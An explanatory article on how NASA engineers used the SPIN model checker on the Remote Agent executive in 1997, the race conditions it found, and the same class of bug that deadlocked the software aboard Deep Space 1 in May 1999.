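# What formal verification of spacecraft autonomy caught and what it missed

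## What does it mean to verify software that decides for itself?

Formal verification uses mathematical analysis to establish that a program, or a model of it, satisfies a precisely stated property. Since 1997, engineers at NASA and elsewhere have applied it to autonomy software, which lets a spacecraft or rover plan its own activities, carry them out and respond to faults without step-by-step commands from Earth. The best-documented case is the Remote Agent, which controlled NASA's Deep Space 1 probe for parts of a week in May 1999. Two years earlier, engineers had used a formal verification tool to find errors in one part of the software. During the flight, an error of the same form in code nobody had checked stopped the Remote Agent.

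Most spacecraft of the 1990s followed time-ordered commands. A large operations team wrote these for each activity and made sure that every sequence respected the known operating constraints. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues) describes an alternative in which operators state the goals for a given period and software on board works out the commands. This is useful partly because a signal from Mars can take 20 minutes to reach Earth, and a probe behind a planet has no link at all.

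### From a goal to a camera command

The Remote Agent had three main parts: a planner, an executive and a diagnosis system named Livingstone. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) traces a single goal through all three. Deep Space 1 navigated partly by photographing asteroids that served as beacons, and the stored goal was to spend an hour a day determining the probe's orbit.

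The planner turns goals into a timed plan of activities. It starts from an incomplete plan, containing little more than the goals and the spacecraft's current state, and adds activities until the plan satisfies every constraint in its domain model, which describes the spacecraft and its limits. For example, the model includes the constraint that determining the orbit requires pictures of beacon asteroids, so the planner queries the navigation software for suitable asteroids and adds an imaging task. The camera must point at the asteroid, so the planner also adds a turn. Under the model, imaging can't happen while the ion engine is thrusting, which limits when the task can be scheduled. Generating one plan took 50 to 90 minutes on the probe's 20 MHz processor.

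The executive carries out the plan by running concurrent tasks, issuing commands and reacting to failures. It breaks "take navigation images" into steps: switch the camera on, take a number of snapshots, and check throughout that the camera stays on. Another task might need the camera off, so each task first locks the condition it needs, in this case "camera on", in a shared table.

Livingstone receives the same commands and uses its own domain model to predict what the sensors should show. After "camera on", the switch sensor and the current sensor should both show that the camera has power. If they don't, Livingstone searches for the most likely combination of faults that explains the readings (perhaps a stuck switch or a bad sensor). On request, it gives the executive the least demanding recovery, such as repeating the command or resetting a device. If every recovery fails, the executive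 drops the whole plan, puts the spacecraft into a standby state and requests a new plan that doesn't use the camera.

Each part relies on a domain model. The planner and Livingstone in particular also have general reasoning code, the engine, which stays the same from mission to mission while the domain model changes. Errors can therefore come from at least two sources, faulty reasoning in the engine or a wrong description of the spacecraft in the domain model.

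### Why scenario tests cover so little of it

A scenario test feeds a program a prepared series of inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones. Pecheur explains in *Verification and Validation of Autonomy Software at NASA* that this suits conventional flight software because human operators trigger each command sequence from outside, and a test harness can take the operators' place. An autonomous controller closes the control loop on board by reading the sensors, selecting a response and reading the sensors again. This makes it hard for a tester to find a place to connect the test harness, and harder still to steer the program into the situation of interest.

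There are also far too many situations to test them all. The right response to a dead camera depends on which component failed, when it failed, what else the plan contained and which recoveries the executive had already tried, so the number of combinations grows quickly. The Remote Agent team ran a batch of 269 planner tests on ordinary workstations for every software release. But on one of the most realistic testbeds, which had flight-type hardware and could not run faster than real time, they managed only ten tests in four weeks.

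Bernard and colleagues did not think this made the Remote Agent unique. They pointed out that conventional fault protection and attitude control also issue commands based on current readings, and that engineers gain confidence in those systems by testing them within a predictable envelope. This seems a fair reply about the range of situations, at least in kind if not in degree, but it helps much less with scheduling.

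The executive runs many tasks on one processor, and a scheduler switches between them at moments that a test script does not control. Each possible order in which the steps of concurrent tasks can run is an interleaving. The steps within each task keep their order, so an interleaving of two tasks with m and n steps amounts to a choice of which m of the m + n slots go to the first task. The number of choices, as the concurrency notes of LMU (Loyola Marymount University) set out, is

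(m + n)! / (m! n!)

The steps of two tasks can be interleaved in 20 ways if each task has 3 steps, and in 184,756 ways if each has 10. Adding tasks also raises the number. *Introduction to Concurrency*, an online course text, lists 1,680 interleavings for three tasks of 3 steps each and more than 63 million for four tasks of 4 steps each.

The LMU notes use a bank deposit to show how concurrent tasks can go wrong. Suppose an account holds $500 and two tasks each deposit $100. Each task reads the balance, adds 100 to its private copy and writes the result back. Of the 20 possible interleavings, only the two in which one task finishes before the other starts end with $700. In the other 18, both tasks read $500 and write $600, so one deposit is lost. This is a race condition, an error that appears only when tasks run in certain orders. The usual fix is to make the three steps a critical section,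 which is code that must run without another task intervening, so that only the two correct orders remain possible.

Tests can easily miss this error, even though 18 of the 20 possible orders are bad, because a scheduler does not pick among them at random. It typically lets a task run for a long stretch before switching, so three adjacent steps nearly always finish together and the test passes. According to Nayak and colleagues, the race that stopped the Remote Agent in flight had resolved harmlessly in thousands of earlier runs on the ground. In flight it caused a deadlock, in which each of several tasks waits for something only another of them can provide.

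### How a model checker works

Model checking automatically searches every reachable state of a finite model for a violation of a stated property. Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States and Joseph Sifakis in France developed it independently in the early 1980s. In *Model Checking*, written for their 2007 Turing Award, they explain that such a tool needs a language for stating the property, a model of the system as a state machine, and a search procedure.

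The deposit example is small enough to follow by hand. A state records everything in the model that can change: how far each task has got, what each private copy contains, and the balance. A transition is one step by one task. In the starting state, the account holds $500 and neither task has begun. The property is that in every state the model can reach where both tasks have finished, the balance is $700.

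Suppose the checker always tries the first task before the second. Its first complete run makes both deposits and ends at $700, as it should. The checker then backs up to the last state in which the second task could have moved instead, just before the first task writes. From there the second task reads $500, the first writes $600, and the second adds $100 to its copy and writes $600 again. This second run violates the property, so the checker stops and reports a counterexample, the sequence of steps from the start to the violation. A programmer can see from those six steps where the deposit was lost.

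A checker also records the states it has visited and never explores one twice. Two tasks of 10 steps have 184,756 interleavings but only 11 × 11 = 121 combinations of positions, so if the order didn't affect the data, the checker would have 121 states to explore. Computer Things' *What makes concurrency so hard?* (2024) observes more generally that different orders mostly pass through the same states. A test suite revisits those states because every run starts again from the beginning.

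"Never" is one kind of property. Specialists call it a safety property: nothing bad happens. The other main kind is "eventually", or liveness: something good happens. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, give a real one from the executive. Whenever a condition that some task has locked stops holding on the spacecraft, every task that depends on it must eventually get word of the problem. In the notation of temporal logic, a formal language for statements about change over time, with □ for "always" and ◇ for "eventually", this becomes

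□ (condition broken → ◇ tasks informed)

A model checker can refute such a claim, but a test can't, because the promised event might still happen after the test ends. An endless run through a finite number of states has to repeat itself, so the checker looks for a loop that the system can reach and in which the event never happens. *The Model Checker SPIN* (Holzmann, 1997) reports that checking simple properties of this kind about doubles the search time and needs hardly any extra memory. NASA's engineers used SPIN, which Holzmann built at Bell Laboratories, on the executive.

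### Too many states

The method's weakness is the size of the search. If each of n concurrent tasks can be in m states, the whole system can be in as many as mⁿ. Two tasks with 11 states each have 121 combinations, and ten such tasks have about 26 billion, even if the model includes no data. This growth is called state explosion, and Clarke and colleagues regard it as unavoidable in the worst case.

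Several techniques raise this limit. If two steps use nothing in common, their order doesn't matter, so the checker needs to try only one. Holzmann reports that this typically saves 10 to 90 percent of memory and time. Symbolic model checkers use logical formulas to represent whole sets of states at once, and have handled systems with more than 10¹²⁰ states. But those results came from highly regular systems, such as circuits. Pecheur notes that the formulas can grow exponentially, and that software is harder to check than hardware because programs create new tasks as they run and use data structures with no fixed size.

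Engineers use abstraction, which means dropping detail from a program, to make its model small enough to search. It is a theorem that if the abstract model allows every move the real system allows, and never merges two states that differ in a fact mentioned by the property being checked, then any property that holds on all paths of the abstract model also holds on all paths of the real system. But a property can hold on the real system and fail in the abstract model. Suppose a machine cycles through three states and stops in one of them. If the engineer merges the other two, the merged state gains a transition to itself, so the abstract model can run forever without stopping, which the machine never does. A checker would then report a spurious counterexample. This wastes time but does no other harm, because comparing the counterexample with the original system shows that it is spurious.

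Abstractions are dangerous when they leave out real behavior. If an engineer models four components because five would take too long, no theorem guarantees that the result extends to five, and Pecheur warns that a property can hold for four and fail for five. The engineer can trace any error found in such a model back to the code to see whether it is real, but if none is found, some doubt remains. Pecheur therefore places model checking nearer to testing than to proof. It covers vastly more orders of events than a test suite could, but it misses implementation details that only tests of the finished program will show.

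Other formal methods have different tradeoffs. Theorem proving constructs a logical proof that a program meets its requirement. It has no limit on the number of states, but an expert has to guide it. Static analysis examines code without running it, often by approximating the states the program could reach. Runtime monitoring checks a property while the system runs. *Glass Box at Orbit* (2026), a design for small autonomous satellites, relies on runtime monitoring to complement model checking.

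Pecheur proposes using different methods to verify the engines and domain models of software like the Remote Agent. Engines consist of well-studied, mostly sequential algorithms, so their designers can verify them once and for all by theorem proving. Domain models are new for each mission and already abstract, so they suit model checking. Even with a sound engine and a correct domain model, a planner may fail to find a plan that exists, because it searches by rules of thumb.

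### Verification and validation

All of these methods check whether software meets its specification, a precise statement of what the software must or must not do, but they can't establish whether the specification is a good one. Engineers call answering the first question verification and answering the second validation. NASA's systems engineering handbook phrases the two questions as "Was the end product realized right?" and "Was the right end product realized?"

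The Remote Agent's planner added up the peak power of all simultaneous activities, with 2,416 watts for thrusting in one version of the domain model, and kept the total below the solar panel output that the operations team had predicted. A model checker could in principle verify that no plan ever exceeds that prediction. The result would be correct even if the panels delivered less than predicted, but the spacecraft could still run short of power. Finding that mistake requires comparing the prediction with the panels' actual output.

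## What did model checking find in the Remote Agent's executive in 1997?

Klaus Havelund, Mike Lowry and John Penix of NASA's Ames Research Center used SPIN to check part of the Remote Agent's executive in April and May 1997, about a year and a half before Deep Space 1 launched. They found five errors. Four could appear only when concurrent tasks ran in particular orders, and the fifth wasted some processor time without doing harm. One of the four had the same form as the error that stopped the Remote Agent in flight two years later.

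The project qualified the Remote Agent by conventional testing, so the mission didn't depend on the result of the 1997 study, which ran alongside that work as a trial of model checking. The study took place at the start of a spiral development process, in which a team designs, builds and tests a program in repeated rounds, so the developers still had time to act on any findings.

### The lock table and the daemon

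The executive had three layers. The lowest worked much like an operating system, running many tasks at once and keeping them from interfering with each other. The middle layer contained the plan runner and similar modules, and the top layer consisted of task programs specific to the mission. The 1997 study covered only some services of the lowest layer. *Formal analysis of a space-craft controller using SPIN* (Havelund, Lowry and Penix, 2001) describes that layer as a specialized programming language, ESL, which extends a multitasking version of LISP. Erann Gat developed ESL at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL).

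The services in question managed the shared table in which tasks lock the conditions they need. Once a task has entered its condition, say "camera on", in this lock table, it brings the condition about. A yes-or-no field in the table records that it has succeeded, and only after that does the task start on its main job. (The programmers called these conditions "properties", which is confusing here, because model checking uses the same word for the claims under test.)

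A condition can stop holding while a task still depends on it, for example if the camera loses power halfway through a series of pictures. To detect this, the executive also keeps a database of every condition that currently holds on board. A condition counts as broken if some task has locked it, the table marks it as achieved, and the database no longer contains it. The "achieved" field prevents a false alarm after a task locks "camera on" but before the camera comes on, when the condition is in the table but not yet in the database.

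A background task called the daemon compares the table with the database. If it finds a broken condition, it has to interrupt the tasks that depend on that condition. The daemon is normally asleep, meaning the scheduler gives it no processor time. Any change to the table or the database sends a signal, called an event, that wakes it.

Signals only wake a task that is already asleep. If the database changes while the daemon is busy with a comparison, the signal has no effect on it. The programmers saw this problem and gave each kind of event a counter that goes up by one whenever the event occurs. Before going to sleep, the daemon adds up the counters and checks whether the total has changed. In outline, its program is:

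```
repeat forever:
    compare the lock table with the database and repair any mismatch
    if the event counters still add up to the remembered total:
        sleep until the next event
    otherwise:
        remember the new total
```

If an event arrives during the comparison, the total no longer matches, so the daemon repeats the comparison. This looks safe, probably even on a second reading.

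### From 3,000 lines of LISP to 500 lines of PROMELA

SPIN takes models written in its own language, PROMELA, and can't read LISP. In PROMELA, a program is a set of processes that share variables and pass messages. The model must be closed. *Reliable design of concurrent software*, from the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, explains that this means leaving no part of the system's behavior undefined. A program's behavior depends on its inputs, so the modeler has to include whatever produces them. For the executive, this meant adding an environment that could make a condition fail while the tasks were running.

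The LISP program had about 3,000 lines and the PROMELA model had 500. Havelund and colleagues kept the operations on the lock table and dropped most of the rest. They also limited the number of tasks and conditions to keep the search small.

The limit on tasks is the dangerous kind of abstraction because it removes real behavior. The team also made most of its simplifications informally and did not prove that errors in the LISP code would still appear in the model. Havelund and colleagues accept that some may be missing.

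The published model stores the daemon's remembered total in one byte, so the total can't go above 255, while an integer in LISP can grow without limit. This hardly matters in a model that produces only a few events, but someone had to judge this and many similar choices by eye.

The simplifications weren't tailored to the properties being checked either, because the team stated those properties only after building the model. In hindsight, Havelund and colleagues compare their simplifications to program slicing, a technique that keeps only the statements relevant to a chosen part of a program's behavior. They seem a little surprised that such an ad hoc approach worked so well.

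Every error that SPIN found in the model was also an error in the LISP code, so the team had no spurious counterexamples to dismiss. But we can't tell from this how many other errors were in the 2,500 lines missing from the model.

The translation was laborious because LISP is much more expressive than PROMELA. At the time, PROMELA lacked procedures, which are pieces of code that a programmer writes once and calls by name. The study prompted the addition of a simple version of procedures to SPIN. According to a 1998 newsletter for SPIN users, archived on Netlib, the tool inserts a copy of the procedure's code wherever the model calls it, so a procedure cannot call itself.

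### The two properties

Ron Keesing and Barney Pell, from the Remote Agent's programming team, explained parts of the executive to the verifiers and suggested properties to check. So the specification came at least partly from people who knew what the code was supposed to do. The study tested two properties.

The release property requires every task to release all of its locks before it ends. To check this, the team placed an assertion at the end of each task. An assertion is a statement that must be true whenever the program reaches it. SPIN reports an error if, in any interleaving, a task ends with one of its locks still in the table.

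The abort property is the liveness property quoted earlier, □ (condition broken → ◇ tasks informed). Here "informed" means "terminated", so every task that relies on the broken condition must eventually end, either by itself or because the daemon aborts it.

An assertion can't express this, because there is no single point in the program at which the promise falls due. SPIN instead takes the negation of the formula and searches for a run that satisfies it. The negation is

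◇ (condition broken ∧ □ ¬ tasks informed)

In words, a condition is broken at some moment, and from then on the tasks that depend on it are never all notified. SPIN converts this formula into a small state machine known as a Büchi automaton, which needs only two states here. The machine waits in the first state and may move to the second at any moment when a condition is broken and not all the dependent tasks have been notified. It can remain in the second state only while some of those tasks have still not been notified. SPIN runs this machine in step with the model and looks for a run on which the machine reaches the second state and stays there forever. Such a run is a counterexample to the abort property, and an engineer can replay it step by step in a simulator. If there is no such run, the property holds in the model.

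Neither property covers the lock table's main purpose, which is to prevent conflicting locks. If an error had allowed one task to lock "camera on" and another to lock "camera off", one of the two conditions would soon have failed. But the run would still have satisfied both properties as long as the daemon then aborted the right task and that task released its locks.

### How the daemon could miss an event

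The counterexample that matters most for the Remote Agent's later history violated the abort property. SPIN found the following order of events, illustrated here with a camera and invented numbers. An imaging task has locked "camera on", the camera is on, and the daemon's stored total is 7.

1. The daemon compares the lock table with the database and finds that they agree.
2. It adds up the event counters and gets 7, the same as the remembered total. Nothing has happened since it last looked, so its next step is to go to sleep.
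3. Before it takes that step, the scheduler switches to another task. The camera loses power, "camera on" disappears from the database, and an event goes out. The counters now add up to 8. The signal would wake the daemon if it were asleep, but it isn't asleep yet.
4. The scheduler switches back. The daemon has already made its test and doesn't repeat it, so it goes to sleep.
5. The table still lists "camera on" as achieved, and the database doesn't contain it. The imaging task carries on with a camera that is off.

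The error occurs only if the camera fails after the daemon tests the counters but before it sleeps, in which case the failure goes unnoticed. This is one of four possible interleavings if one round of the daemon's loop is treated as three steps (compare, test the counters, sleep) and the camera failure as a single step in another task. If the failure comes before the comparison, the comparison reveals it. If it comes between the comparison and the test, the total has changed and the daemon repeats the loop. If it comes after the daemon has fallen asleep, the signal wakes the daemon.

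This order of events is one of four possible orders, and a model checker tries them all. On a real processor, the test and the sleep run one right after the other and take almost no time, so the camera would have to fail and the scheduler would have to switch tasks in the tiny gap between them. A tester who deliberately cut the camera's power hundreds of times might never hit that gap. A careful programmer could miss the bug too, because the counters were there to catch events that arrive at awkward moments, and they do catch nearly all of them.

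The error delays the warning until the next event of any kind, which wakes the daemon and leads it to make the comparison that reveals the broken condition. In a busy executive, with tasks constantly taking and releasing locks, that might not take long. But the code puts no limit on the delay, and a spacecraft may well be in a quiet period when something fails. If no further event ever arrives, the warning never comes. Such a run is enough to violate the abort property, which requires the abort to happen eventually.

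Havelund and colleagues proposed putting the test and the sleep into one critical section, so that the scheduler couldn't switch tasks between them. This removes the third of the four interleavings. An event now arrives either before the test, in which case the total has changed, or after the daemon is asleep, in which case the signal wakes it. The daemon must give up its exclusive hold on the processor as it falls asleep, otherwise no other task could run and wake it.

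### A lock without an owner

The error that violated the release property also came from a badly timed interrupt, but this time the daemon worked correctly and the damage occurred in the task it interrupted.

The programmers knew that the daemon might abort a task at any point, and that an aborted task could end without releasing its locks. They therefore made the executive run the lock-releasing code before the task ended if an interrupt arrived while the task was working. Only the lock-releasing code itself lacked this protection. SPIN's counterexample, again using the camera, goes as follows.

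1. The imaging task takes its last picture and begins to release its lock on "camera on".
2. Before the release takes effect in the table, the camera loses power.
3. The daemon wakes up and compares the table with the database. The lock is still there, the table marks the condition as achieved, and the database no longer contains it. By definition the condition is broken, so the daemon interrupts the task.
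4. The task ends in the middle of the release, and the lock stays in the table.

Havelund and colleagues call this error particularly nasty, because everything except the release was safe. The window for this error is again very narrow. The protection would have worked if the camera had failed a little earlier, while the task was still taking pictures. If it had failed a little later, the lock would already have been gone, so the condition wouldn't have counted as broken and the daemon wouldn't have interrupted anything.

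The consequences look worse than those of the missed event because they don't resolve with time. The task that held the lock no longer exists, so no task is left to release it. A later task that needs the camera off would conflict with the "camera on" lock, which might stay in the table indefinitely.

The best way to repair the code also isn't obvious. Wrapping the release in a second layer of protection would only shrink the gap, because another interrupt could arrive during that layer. An uninterruptible release would close the gap. So would a separate routine that clears the locks of dead tasks, but it would add more concurrent code to check.

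Another reason a test suite would have had trouble with this error is that the run ends with a task that has finished its pictures and a camera that has failed, which both look normal in a test of camera failures. Nothing visible goes wrong until another task requests the camera, perhaps hours later, when the problem would be hard to trace to the original interrupt. The assertion at the end of each task catches the error when it happens.

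### The other three errors

SPIN found two more violations of the abort property. Havelund and colleagues mention them only briefly, as two more flawed fragments of code. They class all four errors as classical concurrency errors, caused by processes interleaving in unexpected ways.

The fifth finding was an inefficiency, a piece of code that ran twice where once would have been enough. The researchers don't identify the code, but the daemon's own loop can repeat work in this way, which may or may not be what they meant. Suppose the daemon is asleep with a remembered total of 7 when an event arrives. It wakes and compares the table with the database. Then it finds that the counters add up to 8, remembers the 8, and repeats the comparison before it can sleep. The second comparison is unnecessary unless something changed during the first.

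Publications differ slightly on the number of errors. The summary of the original NASA technical report of April 1998, reprinted in the newsletter on Netlib, lists five errors and calls four of them important. In their later account of the work before and after the flight, Havelund and colleagues mention "five concurrency errors" in the abstract but classify only four that way in the body. The abstract of the 2001 journal article and a slide in Pecheur's *Model Checking for Autonomy Software* also give five. The detailed description is the most reliable, and it supports four concurrency errors and one harmless inefficiency.

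### Twelve weeks of modeling and seconds of search

Building the model took about 12 person-weeks over six calendar weeks, and checking it took about one more week. Pecheur, who worked in the same group at Ames, reports a month and a half for the modeling and less than a week for the checking.

Running SPIN took very little of that week. The team ran several versions of the model, and SPIN typically explored between 3,000 and 200,000 states in each, using 2 to 7 megabytes of memory and taking between half a second and 20 seconds. The searches were exhaustive, although SPIN skipped redundant orderings of independent steps and stored the states in compressed form.

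These state counts are modest. Because states multiply so fast, a model limited to 200,000 of them can include only a handful of tasks with very little data. Other people's models from the same period and the following years varied widely in size. A public collection of PROMELA models at the Technical University of Denmark, which also lists the spacecraft controller, includes a bus arbiter with 129 states and a communication protocol with about 28 million. The executive's model was small enough that the team could change it, run SPIN again and get an answer almost immediately.

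Human effort, rather than the machine's capacity, therefore limited the study. Nearly all the effort went into reading the LISP code, deciding what to leave out and rewriting the rest by hand in a language with fewer features. Havelund and colleagues drew the same conclusion, and their group later developed tools to automate the translation and abstraction. They built the tools for Java because they doubted LISP had much of a future at NASA.

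Thirteen person-weeks of work covered only 3,000 lines of code in one layer of one of the Remote Agent's three components. At that rate, modeling the whole system by hand would have been a very large project. But a second study of the same code should have taken less effort, since the model already existed and the properties were easy to change.

### What the developers thought of it

The verifiers reported their counterexamples to the developers, who acknowledged the errors. Havelund and colleagues thank Gat, who wrote ESL, for his responses to the error reports. They write that the Remote Agent's programmers said the study had a major impact, found errors that would probably not have been found otherwise, and identified a major design flaw.

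The 1998 summary and the body of the account published after the flight say that testing would probably not have found the errors. The abstract of that account drops "probably" and says the developers acknowledged that testing would not have found them. The 2001 abstract drops the word too. Pecheur, on his slide, more cautiously calls the errors hard to find by traditional testing. All of these statements were reported by the people who did the verification, and nobody ran an experiment in 1997 to see whether testers would have found the same errors. "Probably" seems the right strength. The claim is easy to believe because the errors depend on such precise timing, and the later in-flight failure of code with the same mistake, after long testing on the ground, is good evidence for it.

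Less is known about the design flaw. The 2001 abstract links it to one of the five errors without identifying which. The lock-release error looks like a better candidate than the missing critical section, which sounds like a coding slip that a programmer can fix in a few lines. Choosing a repair for the lock-release error was more awkward. But this is a guess, and the flaw could equally lie behind one of the two violations that Havelund and colleagues mention only briefly. The developers had not resolved the flaw when the technical report came out in April 1998, a year after the study and six months before launch. Deep Space 1 had been in space for nine days when the team presented the work at the SPIN98 workshop in Paris on November 2.

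## What stopped the Remote Agent in flight?

A deadlock between two tasks in the executive stopped the Remote Agent on May 18, 1999, less than a day after it took control of Deep Space 1. The code contained the same mistake that SPIN had found in the daemon two years earlier. A task checked for new events and then went to sleep, and another task could run between those two steps.

### The first run

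The Remote Agent team originally had three weeks for the flight experiment, starting on May 10. But a fault on May 6 put the spacecraft into safe mode, and recovery took about a week. The project also took back the third week to prepare for an asteroid encounter in July. According to Nayak and colleagues, only the week of May 17 remained, so the team skipped a 12-hour warm-up that would have used a plan made on the ground and went straight to the main two-day scenario.

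At 11:04 a.m. Pacific time on Monday, May 17, a telemetry packet confirmed that the scenario had started. The planner soon alarmed the team by backtracking far more than it had in a ground test the day before. The spacecraft had a different file of candidate asteroids, so the planner was solving a slightly different problem, but it still found a valid plan. A simulated fault then made the camera switch appear stuck on. After several failed attempts to turn the camera off, the executive got a new plan that left it on. Under that plan, the spacecraft photographed its asteroids, turned, and started its ion engine.

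Around 7:00 on Tuesday morning, the team noticed that the executive had not sent the command to stop thrusting. It had stopped executing the plan, though the rest of the Remote Agent was running normally and the spacecraft was in no danger. By then the experiment had met about 70 percent of its objectives.

Rayman, the mission's chief engineer, explains in *Dr. Marc Rayman's Mission Log* (1999) that the operators first sent commands to learn more about the software's state, before doing anything that might change it. Each exchange took at least 13.5 minutes, the round-trip time of a radio signal. The Remote Agent also sent a telemetry packet for every significant event. Bernard and colleagues report that these packets let the team immediately rule out an aborted plan or a single missing command.

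A ground command halted the experiment at 4:10 p.m., according to a JPL status report in SpaceDaily's *Bug In Deep Space Infects HAL* (1999). By late afternoon the team had traced the problem to a missing critical section in the code that executes plans. On Friday, May 21, a new six-hour scenario met the remaining 30 percent of the objectives, although a lost message unrelated to the deadlock kept the ion engine off that day.

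### One switch at the wrong moment

Havelund and colleagues published the main loop of the faulty task, after anonymizing it, but not the task it was communicating with. Visser (2006) wrote a simplified version of both in Java as an example for NASA's Java PathFinder, a model checker for Java programs. In outline, with invented names for the tasks and events, the two programs are:

```
responder, repeat forever:
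    if the request counter equals the remembered number:
        sleep until the next request
    remember the request counter
    signal a reply

requester, repeat forever:
    signal a request
    if the reply counter equals the remembered number:
        sleep until the next reply
    remember the reply counter
```

The tasks are supposed to take turns. The requester signals a request and sleeps, then the responder wakes and signals a reply, which wakes the requester. The counters serve the same purpose as in the daemon.

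Suppose the requester and responder have exchanged five requests and five replies without trouble. The responder has just signaled the fifth reply, waking the requester, and returned to the top of its loop.

1. The responder compares the request counter, 5, with the number it remembers, also 5. It has no new request to deal with, so its next step is to go to sleep.
2. Before it takes that step, the scheduler switches to the requester. The requester remembers the fifth reply, returns to the top of its own loop and signals a sixth request. The request counter goes up to 6. The signal would wake the responder if it were asleep, but it isn't asleep yet.
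3. The requester compares the reply counter, 5, with the number it remembers, also 5. It goes to sleep until the next reply.
4. The scheduler switches back to the responder, which has already made its test and doesn't repeat it. It goes to sleep until the next request.

The responder is now waiting for a request, and the requester is waiting for a reply. Each needs a signal that only the other can send, so neither will run again.

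Steps 1, 2 and 4 match the missed event in the daemon almost exactly, and putting a critical section around the test and the sleep fixes both. The consequences are much worse here because of step 3. Any event from any task would wake the daemon, so its error caused a delay, possibly a short one. The responder depends on one other task for its next event, and that task is asleep, waiting for the responder.

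In *Model Checking Programs*, Visser, Havelund and colleagues call a missing critical section of this kind a programming mistake rather than a design error. That seems right, because "the responder waits for a request and then replies" is a good design, and few design documents would be detailed enough to mention the gap between a test and a sleep.

ESL, the executive's programming language, was supposed to spare programmers from handling such details. ESL's author, Erann Gat (now Ron Garret), recalls in Bell's podcast interview *LISP in Space* that a programmer working under him introduced the error. The programmer couldn't get the required behavior from ESL's own constructs, which were meant to prevent deadlocks, and called a lower-level LISP construct instead. Garret blames himself for never making clear that this was off limits.

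The published code is consistent with this account. It reads the event counter through a name with a double colon, which in LISP usually means that a program is accessing something internal to a package. Visser likewise attributes the defect to tasks that read an event's counter directly instead of through the operations that protect it.

Garret's memory is less reliable on other points. He puts the spacecraft 150 million miles away, with a round-trip signal time of an hour, but Rayman recorded half that distance in his log. He also remembers the team freeing the executive by injecting an event and then continuing the scenario, whereas in all the 1999 accounts the team stopped the experiment and ran a new scenario on Friday. His explanation of the error is plausible, but it rests on one person's recollection two decades later.

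### The pyramid of testbeds

The team had tested the Remote Agent extensively. Bernard and colleagues describe six kinds of test platform, from ordinary workstations to a testbed with spare flight hardware. The cheap platforms were plentiful, but other parts of the project also needed the realistic ones.

| Platform | Processor | Stand-in for the spacecraft | Speed (real time = 1) | Formal tests |
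|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNIX workstations | SPARC | the team's own simulators | 35 | 269, on each of 6 releases |
| Babybeds | PowerPC | the team's own simulators | 7 | over 300, on each of 6 releases |
| Radbed | flight type | the team's own simulators | 1 | shared the babybed tests |
| Papabed | flight type | the project's official simulators | 1 | 10, run once |
| Hotbench | flight type | flight spares and simulators | 1 | 10, on each of 2 releases |
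| DS1 testbed | flight type | flight spares and simulators | 1 | 2, on the final release |

The team therefore ran hundreds of variations on the cheap platforms, only the most likely or most damaging failures on the papabed, and little more than the expected scenario on flight hardware. The Remote Agent exchanged messages with the flight software through the same interfaces on every platform. The team argued that if it responded correctly to a stuck switch on a babybed, it should respond correctly to the same message in space.

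This is a good argument about the content of messages, but it doesn't cover when the scheduler switches between tasks, which depends on the processor, the operating system and whatever else is running. The team had to change how LISP switched tasks because the original scheduler relied on a frequent interrupt, which went against the design principles of Deep Space 1's flight software. They replaced it with a less frequent wake-up call from the flight software's own timing services. On the cheaper platforms, the simulator could also skip over hours of idle time in a second. A babybed could run a scenario hundreds of times without producing the timing the spacecraft would.

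The choice of tests also mattered. The testers mainly wanted to find errors in the domain models, so they varied the goals, the faults, the timing of the faults and the spacecraft's responses. Much of the executive's testing came from 54 tests designed for the planner and 110 designed for Livingstone, plus twenty scenarios that exercised all the parts together. Bernard and colleagues write that they tested the engines and the interfaces between them only as a side effect of testing the models. They still consider this a reasonable use of limited resources for code that had gone unchanged for years and worked with many different models. Newer code had no such history, and they concluded that formal methods should have been applied to the logic of the engines, above all the concurrent executive.

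The team did run realistic tests. Havelund and colleagues report that the deadlock never occurred in over 300 hours of system-level testing on JPL's flight system testbed.

### How long a race can stay hidden

Nobody measured how likely the race was, so the numbers in this calculation are purely illustrative. Suppose that the bad order comes up with probability p on each pass through the responder's loop, independently of every other pass. The chance that it stays hidden for N passes is

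(1 − p)ᴺ ≈ e^(−pN)

We can set N to 3,000, since team member Nicola Muscettola says in JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999) that there were about 3,000 ground runs. A run may have included several passes, or none if it tested only the planner. We can also assume 20 passes in flight before the deadlock, though that figure is invented.

| p | Chance of staying hidden for 3,000 passes | Chance of appearing within 20 passes |
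|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | practically zero | 18% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% | 0.2% |

No single value of p makes it likely that the race would be absent from ground testing and then occur within 20 passes in flight. A race common enough to show up in 20 passes would have shown up on the ground too. Even the most favorable value of p, about 1 in 3,000, gives this combination a chance of only about 1 in 400.

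If p was 1 in 10,000 on the ground and different timing raised it to 1 in 100 in flight, the chance of a clean record on the ground followed by a deadlock in flight is 74% × 18%, or about 13%. Two adjustable numbers will always fit better than one, so the better fit doesn't prove that the timing changed. Still, bad luck alone looks like a poor explanation if the ground runs were comparable to the flight, and they probably weren't. Havelund and colleagues also think the timing was different. They write that the deadlock occurred under conditions nobody had anticipated in testing, though they don't identify those conditions. The planner's unexpectedly long search would have changed the load on the processor early in the run, but nobody knows whether that affected the race many hours later.

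Assuming that the passes are independent also favors the testers. Repeated runs of one scenario on one machine tend to have similar timing, so 3,000 runs may amount to far fewer independent trials.

The 300 hours on the flight system testbed are better evidence, because the conditions were closer to those in flight. But even if the testbed had reproduced the flight timing perfectly, 300 hours without a deadlock could not have ruled out a substantial risk of failure on the first day. If deadlocks occurred at random at an average rate of one per 100 hours, there would be a 5 percent chance of seeing none in 300 hours and about an 18 percent chance of at least one in the first 20 hours of the flight.

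### Why the patch stayed on the ground

The team wrote a patch soon after finding the error. Overnight, in about 10 hours, they also designed the six-hour scenario and tested it with the patch on the papabed. On Wednesday they presented the plan to the Deep Space 1 project, which accepted the new scenario but rejected the patch, so the second run flew with the code that had just deadlocked.

This was consistent with how the team had treated bugs for months. Until the end of 1998, the team fixed the bugs it found. From January 1999, a change control board of senior team members looked at the specific lines of code in every proposed fix and voted on it. The board refused 18 of 66 requests and became stricter as the flight approached, refusing 10 of the first 46 but 6 of the last 10. Nearer the flight, the Deep Space 1 project also set up its own board to review changes.

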